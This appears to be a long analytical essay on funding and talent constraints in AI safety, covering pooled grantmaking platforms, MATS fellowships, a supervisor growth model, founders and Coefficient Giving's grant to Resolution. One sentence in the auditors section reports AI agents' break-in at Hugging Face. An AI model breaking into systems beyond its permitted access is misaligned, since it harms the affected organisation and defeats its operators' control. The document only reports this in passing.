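Suppose an evaluator has $500,000 to allocate. She thinks the first $200,000 for Project A would do 10 units of good per dollar, and the first $400,000 for Project B would do 6. The software allocates $200,000 to A and the remaining $300,000 to B. If another evaluator also wants to fund A and covers half of its $200,000, the first evaluator has another $100,000 for B, which then gets its full $400,000. The evaluators don't have to agree on a single ranking, so an unusual project can get money even if only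 one of them strongly favors it.

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform of the same name that opens a similar system to more donors. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a donor with $10 million would fund a project up to $100,000, and a donor with $5 million would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the richer donor pays about $67,000 and the other pays about $33,000. The second donor also pays the remaining $50,000, for a total of about $83,000.

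On top of their grants, donors pay 3 per cent to the platform and 2 per cent to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. On a $20 million round, these fees would total $1 million, with up to $400,000 going to evaluators. Habryka expects an evaluator to need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 each quarter.

The bill-splitting rule is meant to stop donors from waiting for each other to pay, but it still gives them a reason to hide what they want to fund. If the richer donor leaves the project off the list, the other will still pay the whole $150,000, and the richer donor saves $67,000 for something else. Donors can see each other's plans and respond before they commit, which may discourage this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with shutting out people who try to game its process, and thinks the new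 platform will need to do the same. This may be harder on a larger platform where donors don't know each other.

Paying evaluators a share of the money also rewards them for attracting donors, whether or not their recommendations turn out well. Many evaluators already have demanding jobs. The first group included the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a senior manager at Epoch AI, so the platform takes time from the same small group of experienced people that other organisations want. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with similar amounts each quarter after that. At $20 million a quarter, that would be 8 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

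Regranting, which the FTX Future Fund tried, is faster, particularly if the regranter can pay without asking a committee. Lightcone Commons combines regranting with quarterly rounds. If a regranter gives a project $10,000 immediately and the project wins $50,000 in the next round, the first $10,000 of that award goes back into the regranter's budget. If the project wins nothing, the regranter normally has $10,000 less to give. Regranters whose projects later win awards can therefore keep making grants.

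Regranting works best for small amounts and for people the regranter already knows. Manifund made 234 grants worth $6 million in 2025, or about $26,000 each, and it would take some 39,000 grants of that size to spend $1 billion. Larger grants need more checking, which requires evaluators, who are already in short supply. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy that considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, because it can't evaluate more. Open Philanthropy had passed some of its grantmaking to another organisation that was also short of evaluators, and researchers without the right contacts couldn't apply.

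Governments and scientific funders commonly use outside reviewers, and one commenter wondered why AI safety funders don't do so more. Reviewers can read many applications, particularly if applicants first send something short. The AI Security Institute and its partners received more than 800 applications for the first round of the Alignment Project, asked for full proposals from 101 and announced 60 grants. But the people best able to judge alignment research often work with the applicants, compete with them or have jobs at AI companies. Reviewers also can't make up for a lack of time to investigate. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that the blog's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications and refused some others because it couldn't examine them in enough depth.

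Kim (2026), in *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, suggests that specialists identify and plan projects first, so that funders need only judge whether an applicant can carry out the plan. At present, an applicant has to spot what the field needs, design a project and be the right person to run it, and a grantmaker has to judge all three at once. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, then helps find funding and someone to lead the project, who doesn't have to be the author. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full-time to look for neglected problems.

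This should save time on projects that a specialist can describe in advance, such as a particular test or dataset. It is less suited to a new research organisation, whose founder will probably change the plan within months. A funder still has to judge whether that founder has good ideas. Able people may also be unwilling to spend years on somebody else's project. Kim acknowledges that the people who best understand what the field needs usually have important jobs they don't want to leave.

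The field could also train more grantmakers. Kim is preparing a course, and a commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal proposed letting many people make very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who do well. A funder would learn more about candidates from a year of real decisions than from a written exercise in a job application. But judging the value of most research takes more than a year, so the first budget increases would go to people whose grants looked good to other grantmakers.

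## Researchers and mentors: many applicants, few hires

A grantmaker who finds a good project still needs people to carry it out, and employers report that they can't find the people they need, despite a large number of candidates. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, Zurek (2026) expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more people than McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so they turn away thousands more.

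There can be many applicants and few hires because most applicants are early in their careers, while the hardest posts to fill require experience. Suppose a research group's only senior researcher already supervises four people and has no time for a fifth. Even with 300 applicants and money for another salary, the group may hire nobody unless one of the applicants can work almost alone.

### Counting the applicants

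Low acceptance rates exaggerate how many people miss out, because the same people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 30 places, each will accept 3 per cent of its applicants. But together the fellowships have 300 places, enough for 30 per cent of the applicants.

People also reapply, so adding up the applicants to successive cohorts counts some of them more than once. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and around 120 got offers. A companion page, *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, reports that 569 of these applicants had applied to an earlier cohort.

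Applying takes a lot of time. One unsuccessful MATS applicant recorded spending 22 hours on the application, including 13 on questions from individual mentors (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). If the 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 spent only ten hours each, the total would be 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work.

Despite all these applicants, Zurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few of the 15 to 20 programmes in policy and governance. Zurek suggests that the policy programmes may struggle to find applicants who meet their basic requirements. Another possible reason is that mentors often choose their own fellows, and would lose research time by taking on a weak fellow but not by leaving a place empty.

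There are probably also far more fellows than jobs for them. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Zurek analysed three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. About 520 a year, or 1,571 in total, called for research skills. Even if all of them had suited beginners, that would be one posting for every four or five fellows expected to finish in 2026. The comparison is rough because many employers never advertise on the board, one posting can lead to several hires, and some fellows return to a degree or an existing job.

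### Who employers can't find

MATS has interviewed employers about this twice. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues, including Ryan Kidd of MATS, held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy specialists. They sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, "connectors" come up with new research directions, and "amplifiers" understand the research well enough to manage people and projects.

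In 2024, safety teams at the big AI companies mainly wanted experienced iterators. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, but were generally short of money. Those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers, because they had grown too large for their founders to manage. Few employers wanted more connectors, because most small organisations already had a founder with a research vision and needed people to carry it out. Yet many MATS applicants hoped to be connectors, so part of the shortage was a mismatch between the work people wanted and the work on offer.

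John Teichman held another 23 interviews for MATS in late 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. By then, the main complaint was a lack of senior people to supervise junior ones. A senior researcher can supervise only so many people well, so organisations wanted recruits who could choose good problems and work with little help. Some larger organisations had supervisors available but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits.

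Teichman describes the results as impressions and doesn't report how many interviewees agreed. MATS also chose the organisations and invites donations at the end of its report. But not all the findings favour fellowship programmes. Employers told Teichman that a three-month project is often too short to show whether a researcher can work well without close supervision.

BlueDot, a training organisation, spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They too wanted people who could lead work independently. BlueDot concluded that capable outsiders mostly lack knowledge of the field. It recommended its own course, so it also has an interest in the answer. Zurek's review relies heavily on MATS's publications, and Zurek notes that it was written after only four months in the field. The agreement between these sources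 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

A survey with less connection to MATS, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), gave a different list. The respondents, 38 people running AI safety organisations, found it hardest to recruit chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, none of which are research roles. The two lists are compatible, because an organisation can be short of both research supervisors and people to run the office. But a fellowship that trains only researchers will do little about the second shortage. In *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, Clay (2025) complained that nearly all entry programmes are for researchers, even though most people in the field agree that research isn't its most neglected career.

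Job advertisements show how much the skills in demand vary by employer:

| Employer | Postings | Skills most often required |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

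These percentages measure demand rather than scarcity, since an employer might advertise for a security engineer and find one in a week. But a shortage of AI security specialists is likely, because very few programmes train them and Zurek found that both regulators and companies need them. Of the 349 leadership posts on the board, only 9 per cent called for research skills, while 52 per cent called for management.

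Policy jobs also have requirements unrelated to ability. Working on American policy usually means spending a lot of time in Washington, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Teichman's interviewees most wanted people with direct experience of government, because many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. But Teichman interviewed fewer people about policy than about technical work, and Zurek found hardly any recent public information on what policy organisations need. The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought that one to three years of policy experience was plenty. If they are right, the shortage of people with policy experience will be quicker to fix than the shortage of research supervisors.

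Zurek heard that many operations vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they are more reluctant to hire outsiders as programme managers or heads of operations, who have to judge which projects matter. Zurek wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from organisers in effective altruism. When a commenter questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find. Another reader still found the claim astounding, because environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades.

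The main disagreement is over how long an outsider needs to learn about AI safety. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a capable senior professional could learn enough for most operations and management roles in weeks. A commenter doubted that anyone could learn so quickly without a lot of individual mentoring. If weeks are enough, employers could soon fill many senior posts by recruiting more widely and paying enough to attract experienced people.

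### What fellows do afterwards

MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded an organisation in the area. These figures are impressive for such a short programme, but they don't mean employers are keen to hire most fellows.

Some people work on AI safety without having a job in it. In spring 2024, 36 MATS fellows stayed on for an extension after the main programme. Within five months of finishing, 61 per cent of them were working full-time on AI safety, according to MATS's retrospective. But a third of the group were doing independent research, which usually depends on grants, and only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations. Another 22 per cent were doing PhDs, and 17 per cent had not found employment.

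The 80 per cent also excludes everyone who finished in 2025 or later, when there were many more fellows to compete with. Many alumni would presumably have entered the field without MATS, because, as yams and colleagues explained in 2024, the programme gets better results by choosing applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than by training people from scratch.

The same unsigned analysis covers a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, in which the more successful ones were probably more likely to respond. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills increase what the field can do, while a stronger CV or a reference may only help one candidate get a job over another. They would still add to the field's capacity if the employer would otherwise have hired nobody.

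Other programmes probably don't keep more of their alumni in the field. Clay's figures for several technical and policy fellowships also suggest that about 80 per cent stay, but Clay warned that the figures may be unreliable. Zurek expects lower rates from programmes that are short or remote, or that admit people less committed to AI safety.

### Willing mentors and available supervisors

MATS's own records seem to contradict the idea that mentors are scarce. The programme has increased its number of mentors much faster than its number of fellows:

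| Cohort | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 6 | 31 | 5 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | 77 | 2 |
| Summer 2026 | About 100 | About 120 | 1.2 |

For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had planned for only 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors. The programme could not support them all, so it asked 12 advisers to rate them out of 10. It generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, along with some between 5 and 7 to keep a mix of research areas.

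MATS had more willing mentors than it could support, partly because of its own size. But it finished three fellows short of its target, because some mentors took fewer fellows than it offered them and it struggled to add others late. Whether mentors were scarce depended on the standard applied to them, as it does with job candidates.

Mentoring a fellow is also a smaller commitment than supervising an employee. A fellow leaves after ten or twelve weeks, while a junior researcher may need guidance for years, and the employer has to pay a salary even if the work goes badly. This probably explains why MATS has plenty of mentors while employers say that supervisors are scarce. If so, more fellowship places would increase the number of job applicants without making it easier for employers to hire them.

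Research managers can help each supervisor take on more people. MATS's *Research Manager* describes someone who talks to fellows and their mentors, comments on papers and checks that each project has a workable plan. Suppose a senior researcher has 12 hours a week for supervision and each junior colleague needs four, so the researcher can supervise three people. If a research manager takes over half of the work for each person, the researcher can supervise six in the same time.

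Employers find research managers particularly hard to recruit, though a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called amplifiers, the group that includes research managers, the low-hanging fruit of field-building. Management experience is common in other professions, and the 2024 interviewees often hired amplifiers who had little background in AI safety. The shortage of research managers is therefore one of the easier ones to fix with money. MATS added a track for field-building and founding organisations to its autumn 2026 fellowship, which may also help.

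### How fast the supply of supervisors can grow

A simple growth model shows why experienced people might stay scarce even when donors spend heavily on training. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs.

Let M(t) be the number of people who can supervise others at time t. Suppose that each of them starts training k future supervisors a year, and that a trainee takes d years to become one. Those who qualify now began d years ago, when there were M(t − d) supervisors, so the field gains k × M(t − d) supervisors a year. If the total grows steadily at rate g, the number d years ago was e^(−gd) times today's number. Dividing the yearly gain by today's number gives the growth rate:

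g = k × e^(−gd)

| New supervisors each one trains a year (k) | Years to train one (d) | Growth rate (g) | Time for the total to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 35% | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 3 | 48% | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 1.5 | 48% | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 70% | 1.0 year |

The rates compound continuously, so 35 per cent means an increase of about 42 per cent over a year. Doubling k multiplies the growth rate by much less than two because supervisors take time to train. The faster the field grows, the smaller it was, relative to its size now, when this year's new supervisors started training.

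A value of 1 for k may be optimistic. McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical staff was 21 per cent a year. If the number of supervisors grew at the same pace and training took three years, each supervisor produced only about one new supervisor every three years.

The delay matters even more to anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. With k = 1 and d = 3, a field with 100 supervisors would have about 286 after three years. Donors could double k tomorrow without changing that number, because everyone who will qualify by then has already started training. The first extra supervisors would qualify in the fourth year.

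The cheapest way to raise k is to fund more fellowships. MATS gives each fellow a $5,000 monthly stipend and an $8,000 monthly computing budget, or about $30,000 over ten weeks. A hundred more fellows would therefore cost about $3 million, plus housing, travel and staff. But fellows who leave the field because they can't find a job never become supervisors. Paying for research managers and for junior researchers' salaries in their first few years would probably raise k more than funding another fellowship, provided somebody has time to supervise those researchers.

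It is harder to shorten d. A researcher with a steady salary will learn faster than one who spends half the year applying for grants, and a good manager can give people responsibility earlier. But Teichman's interviewees thought the most elusive skill was research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how large a project should be. People develop it partly by seeing how their projects turn out, and more money won't make a year-long project finish in a month.

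Donors who need supervisors quickly can recruit senior researchers from universities or industry. If 50 joined the field of 100, it would have 150 supervisors at once and would train more people from then on. But in 2024 yams and colleagues thought that outside experimental researchers might need six months or more to retrain. They considered it nearly impossible to recruit outsiders who could set new research directions in AI safety, because people learn to do that mainly by working on the subject.

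If 10 per cent of supervisors stopped supervising each year, growth in the first row of the table would fall from 35 per cent to about 30 per cent. Keeping experienced people therefore helps immediately, unlike most spending on training.

### Other reasons why good people don't get hired

Employers and fellowships may be choosing badly. *MATS fellow selection* reports that applicants' scores on a programming test predicted admission to MATS in three cohorts, but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of their work during the programme. In another part of the analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything the application recorded explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts, with data on 55 to 67 fellows in each.

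These figures probably make selection look worse than it is, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted. Someone who got in with a poor test score usually had another strength that made up for it, so among fellows the test can look useless even if it would have identified weak candidates in the full pool. The ratings may also be unreliable. Mentors tended to give a fellow similar marks on every quality, which suggests they were mostly recording a general impression.

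Even a fairly good selection process will miss many of the best people when places are scarce. Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants and 50 places, and its scores explain a quarter of the variation in how well applicants would do. If both follow a bell curve, only about 12 of the 50 best applicants will get in. The fellows will still be much better than the average applicant, so the fellowship's staff will have little reason to notice the 38 they missed.

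This explains why capable people keep getting rejected, but not why jobs stay empty. An employer that chose almost at random from a strong pool would still fill its posts. Selection errors leave posts empty only if employers know they can't tell candidates apart and would rather wait than risk a bad hire. Teichman's interviewees described something close to this. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a fellowship can but would produce less research. Others wanted longer trials. Both would cost money, and short trials would also take supervisors' time.

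Organisations demand unusual independence from applicants largely because they have too few supervisors, so this demand isn't really a separate explanation for how few people they hire. It could also be a habit from when organisations were smaller. Funders could test this by giving several organisations a research manager and seeing whether they then hired people they would previously have rejected. If they still rejected those people, the standard itself would be the problem.

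Relying on personal connections in hiring makes it hard for applicants to recover from a rejection. Employers told Teichman that their best evidence about a candidate was having worked with that person, or a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. They put little weight on ordinary academic references, because professors tend to praise all their students highly. Most people get to work with a trusted researcher by winning a fellowship or a job, so an able applicant who narrowly misses a fellowship also lacks the reference that would have helped with the next application.

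*AI safety is maturing*, which draws on eight responses, reports the same pattern in operations and management. Four participants said they hired most often through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. Written applications have become less useful since AI made them easy to produce, which gives employers another reason to rely on people they know. However, a leader of a small, established research organisation said that finding operations and management staff wasn't among its main challenges, because a referral had filled its latest vacancy. Hiring this way can fill every post and still leave many outsiders unemployed, but posts stay empty when an organisation runs out of people it knows and doesn't trust its judgement of anyone else.

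As a partial remedy, Teichman's interviewees suggested structured references from fellowship mentors, covering qualities such as independence and speed. These would take little effort and would help fellows whose mentors aren't well known, but not people who never got a fellowship.

Low pay could explain unfilled posts more directly. BlueDot reports that small AI safety organisations can't match salaries at large technology companies and look for people motivated by something other than pay. The companies are also recruiting earlier in people's careers. Anthropic runs a fellowship, and in September 2026 OpenAI began a five-month pilot in which outside researchers work with its staff on safety. These programmes train more people, but they let the companies assess the best candidates early.

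Teichman's interviewees mostly said that organisations don't make offers because nobody has time to supervise the recruit. This suggests that pay isn't the main problem, since nonprofits would then be making offers and losing candidates to employers that pay more. Pay probably matters more for senior staff, who need less supervision and have better alternatives. None of these studies reports how many offers candidates decline or where they go instead, which would help to settle how much pay matters.

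A senior researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a company can still mentor MATS fellows, as staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do. But they can't supervise a nonprofit's employees, so the move may reduce the number of jobs available to fellows without changing the number of fellows.

### Junior staff, AI tools and auditors

AI may be reducing the demand for beginners. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior engineers did, because they noticed when an AI had designed a program badly and told it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite.

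The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could direct AI systems and judge the results. Most of the technical organisations also thought connectors would become more valuable within two years, because AI would be running more of the day-to-day experiments. That would reverse the preferences employers expressed in 2024, when they mostly wanted people to carry out existing plans.

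This is evidence of what employers expected in late 2025, and AI tools have improved a lot since then. Better tools might help beginners by catching their mistakes, or they might do beginners' work in their place. A commenter worried that the jobs employers predicted might never appear, and MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up.

If employers do stop hiring juniors, they will save supervisors' time at first but have fewer supervisors later. In the growth model, k falls immediately, but the shortage appears only after d years. An organisation has little reason to prevent the shortage, since a researcher it trains may leave for a company that pays more. Donors who care about the whole field have more reason to pay for junior posts, unless they expect AI to take over the supervisors' work as well within d years.

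New demand for experienced people is arriving sooner. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors may compete with safety nonprofits for staff, depending on what they examine. Accountancy and cybersecurity firms already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures and controls access to its systems. Testing whether a model would deceive its operators requires the kind of researcher who works at METR, Redwood Research or the AI Security Institute.

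The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what those standards will require. The auditors will likely need some of the same people as AI safety organizations. OpenAI has already used Redwood to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and over half of the AI Security Institute's postings on the 80,000 Hours board asked for research skills. If each of the six companies' auditors needed ten people to test models, that would be 60 people, or a tenth of the technical workers McAleese counted in 2025. It would be a much larger share of those with enough experience to lead an audit, whom nonprofits also want as supervisors.

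## Organisations, founders and computing power

Suppose a funder has $3 million for a new research group and knows five good researchers who would join it. Before the researchers can start, somebody has to set up a legal entity and payroll, rent an office, buy computing time and decide what the group will work on. As the group grows, somebody also has to manage it. The funder can pay for all of this, but few people can do it well, and many of those who can already have senior jobs in the field.

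### How fast an organisation can grow

A new group can avoid some paperwork through fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity holds the group's money and helps with administration. The group still has to choose between being a charity, which depends on a few grantmakers, and being a company, which can raise money from investors. Investors expect a product, so the founders of a company may have to drop research that no customer would buy.

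Researchers usually lead research organisations, and *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* warns that these leaders often spend the first year struggling with administration at the expense of research. Its author has 12 years' experience of setting up young organisations in other sectors but is new to AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn worried about this problem before founding Apollo Research, but wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that it had not arisen, because many good operations people wanted to join the field. Both may be right, since a group of five can manage with one capable organiser, while a group of 50 needs someone who has run a larger organisation before.

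Management limits growth more than paperwork does. If each manager can supervise six people, an organisation of seven needs one manager and an organisation of 43 needs seven. Growing from seven to 43 means recruiting 36 people, six of whom can manage others. New staff also take up time before they save any. If each recruit uses a fifth of an experienced colleague's time in the first year, a group of ten loses two of its original ten person-years if it hires ten people, and six if it hires 30.

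A commenter on Hobbhahn's post used to think that expanding existing organisations was better than founding new ones, because the existing ones already have managers and administrators. After talking to people at several of them, the commenter concluded that expansion was much harder than it looked. Large organisations take longer to change direction, and a mistake by one team damages the reputation of the others.

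Most AI safety organisations are still small. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 68 active technical organisations with 620 full-time staff, an average of about nine each. Coefficient Giving is encouraging the organisations it rates most highly to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. But Coefficient Giving doesn't think every organisation should grow, and says that growing organisations need time to hire and plan, however much money they have.

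### The case for more organisations

In 2023 Hobbhahn called for more organisations. Apollo was hiring for the first time, and he thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of others. He guessed that the field had twice as many capable people as places if he counted only those who could contribute within a month, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no systematic method for these estimates and admitted that, as a new founder, he was bound to be biased.

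He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year, or at most $1.5 million a group. More than half the groups might fail, but he thought little would be lost, since most members would otherwise have had no safety job and could look for one afterwards. Groups could begin by repeating or extending other people's research and develop their own plan later. He answered the objection that mentors were scarce by saying that many fairly junior people would make good mentors if given the chance.

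Hobbhahn also thought the field was growing far too slowly. If alignment is as hard as building the atomic bomb, which took about 130,000 people, the field would need to be hundreds of times larger. He wanted it to grow tenfold every two years, or about thirtyfold in three. McAleese's counts of technical staff only about doubled between 2022 and 2025, and not all of that was real growth.

Cotra, who made Open Philanthropy's technical grants at the time, replied that new organisations often brought complications that academic grants didn't, particularly when their founders were young. Open Philanthropy therefore had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to retrain or do a PhD. Another commenter worried that many independent groups would give people more chances to leak dangerous information or accidentally make AI more capable, and preferred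 new teams to work under existing organisations. A third pointed out that most AI publications come from universities, which could take in more safety researchers.

These objections weaken Hobbhahn's claim that little is lost when a group fails. The failure may damage other groups' reputations, and the group takes up its leader's time. A beginner's time is a small loss, but a beginner is also unlikely to succeed. An experienced researcher who leads a group leaves another organisation with one fewer supervisor.

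Many organisations have started since then. Catalyze Impact, a programme that helps people found AI safety organisations, has introduced 11 new ones. They include Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks, and Luthien, which wants to make methods for controlling untrusted AI systems ready for everyday use. Cryptographers helped found the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit that hopes to define safety precisely enough for designers to build it in from the start. Yet in April 2026 *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* still gave a shortage of organisations as one reason the field was held back.

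### Are founders scarcer than staff?

Ryan Kidd of MATS, the best-known advocate of the view that founders are scarce, had suggested the list to its compilers. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50 per cent a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by 25 per cent. At those rates, applications would multiply by about five in four years, and the number of working researchers by 2.4. Kidd concluded that training programmes and founders were the main constraints.

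Such a gap could also appear if employers lacked money or had very high standards. Kidd runs a training programme and called the essay a set of "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked. But his explanations for a shortage of founders are plausible. People who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious, and founders have to take risks. Researchers in the field also get more status, and often more pay, than people who build organisations.

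Founders may also be scarce because the job needs several qualities at once. Suppose one in five of McAleese's 620 technical staff could set a research direction, one in five could run a team, and one in five would give up a secure job to start an organisation. If these qualities were unrelated, only about five people would have all three. Cofounders can divide the work, but they have to find each other and work well together.

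One founder spent about 18 months building software to automate safety research, and parted from two cofounders in turn. The project raised $125,000 and spent over half of it on computing and contractors. Coefficient Giving eventually turned down a $1 million budget because the team lacked research experience, and the founder stopped work in early 2026. He came to think that a grant too small for the job can be worse than none, because people keep trying without enough money to succeed. It isn't obvious whether this case illustrates a shortage of money or a shortage of founders with the research experience the funder apparently wanted.

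A commenter who had long chosen grants for the Long-Term Future Fund thought Kidd's argument was weak, despite wanting more people to start organisations. The commenter argued that anyone who only wants the field to grow can send people to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR AI, which can take plenty of them. A business that makes something useless loses its customers, but a safety nonprofit can keep doing useless work as long as donors like it, so its founders need unusually good judgement about which problems matter. The commenter expected many founders without that judgement to end up selling training material to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the field that had done this, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The commenter replied that selling training material had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more start-ups would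 do it.

Nobody publishes how many AI safety organisations start each year, how many survive, or how many promising founders fail to raise money. The best evidence of a shortage of founders is that Coefficient Giving is paying for referrals and has put forward ideas for organisations that nobody has started. It describes top talent as the bottleneck and says that "institutions need founders". But it is looking only for founders who meet its own standard, so it could struggle to find them even while dozens of others are unable to get a grant.

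### Very large projects

A funder with enough money might try something much bigger than a research group. In 2021, when donors seemed to have more money than they could use, Todd wanted people who could devise and run much larger projects. Others have suggested a guaranteed income for everyone working on alignment, a cheap town where they could all live, or a network of universities devoted to the subject.

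These plans haven't happened partly because they would need so much money and so many people. At $300,000 a person, a project with 130,000 staff would cost $39 billion a year, about as much as the new giving that Berger expects from AI wealth for all causes combined. If technical staff kept growing at McAleese's fitted rate of 21 per cent a year, reaching 130,000 would take about 28 years. Some ideas, such as a worldwide halt to training large models, also need legal powers that no donor has.

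Smaller versions were affordable but needed someone to lead them, and FTX's collapse removed one of the funders most interested in ambitious plans. Earlier bets may also have made funders cautious. Hobbhahn pointed out that Open Philanthropy had made a large early grant to OpenAI, which became a leading AI developer, and that Redwood Research had grown quickly and then decided to shrink. Kidd blames a wider fear of growth, as in a 2022 memo arguing that a mass movement would dilute the field's quality.

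Funders have since become bolder. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, which had cut back in 2023. Most of the funder's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks have come in 2026, and the largest for AI safety went to an organisation that had barely started.

### How the Resolution grant works

Resolution, formerly called Sequent, is a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. AI companies mostly test a model and correct the bad behaviour they find. Resolution wants stronger reasons, from theory as well as experiments, to expect that a model which behaves well in training will also do so in situations nobody can test. It knows of no single approach likely to achieve this, so it plans to try several at once.

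It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Irving and his colleagues think a large organisation can make faster progress than several small ones, because separate groups that compare ideas every six months would do so only a few times before superintelligence arrives. A large organisation can also spread the cost of security across many projects. To limit the usual drawbacks of size, a handful of research directors will hire their own staff and choose their own problems.

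In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution said that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now.

Part of the funding is conditional because nobody knew in advance how many excellent researchers would join Resolution. If many do, it will probably have good uses for all $160 million, but if few do, the last $52 million might do less good there than the funding bar requires. The terms let the funder wait to see how hiring goes.

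Suppose Resolution has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the conditions in full and otherwise receives only the base. The expected cost of the grant is then $108 million plus 60 per cent of $52 million, or about $139 million. That leaves the funder with about $21 million more for other projects, on average, than if it gave everything at the start. Resolution also benefits, because it can plan for a larger team knowing that the money will be there if it meets the conditions. A separate application for the second part might take months and could fail for unrelated reasons.

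The terms also carry risks. Resolution hasn't published what counts as hiring success. If the test is mainly the number of staff, Resolution will have a reason to lower its standards as it nears the target. Computing needs are even easier to inflate, since AI agents can use up almost any budget. Neither condition depends on whether the research is good, which will probably take longer to judge.

Resolution can also spend more money by paying people more. An advertisement on Effective Altruism's jobs board offers Resolution's research engineers $236,000 to $930,000 a year for in-person work, depending on seniority. If 60 staff cost an average of $500,000 each per year, the base grant would cover them for about three and a half years, with nothing left for computing. At $300,000 each, it would last six years.

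All seven founders Resolution named came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team or from Timaeus, an alignment research nonprofit. The grant may make experienced people more productive, but at first it mostly moved them between organisations. Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams already makes it hard to spend money, and that its own recruitment could make this worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, so it will reduce the field's supply of supervisors while doing little to train new ones.

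### Can money buy research without people?

Resolution expects much of its impact to come from AI doing research. It originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and to seek at least ten times as much if automation worked. That would be $1 billion or more for one organisation, about what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on all its AI grants in 2026. If AI agents can do good research with that money, the field could become short of money again very quickly.

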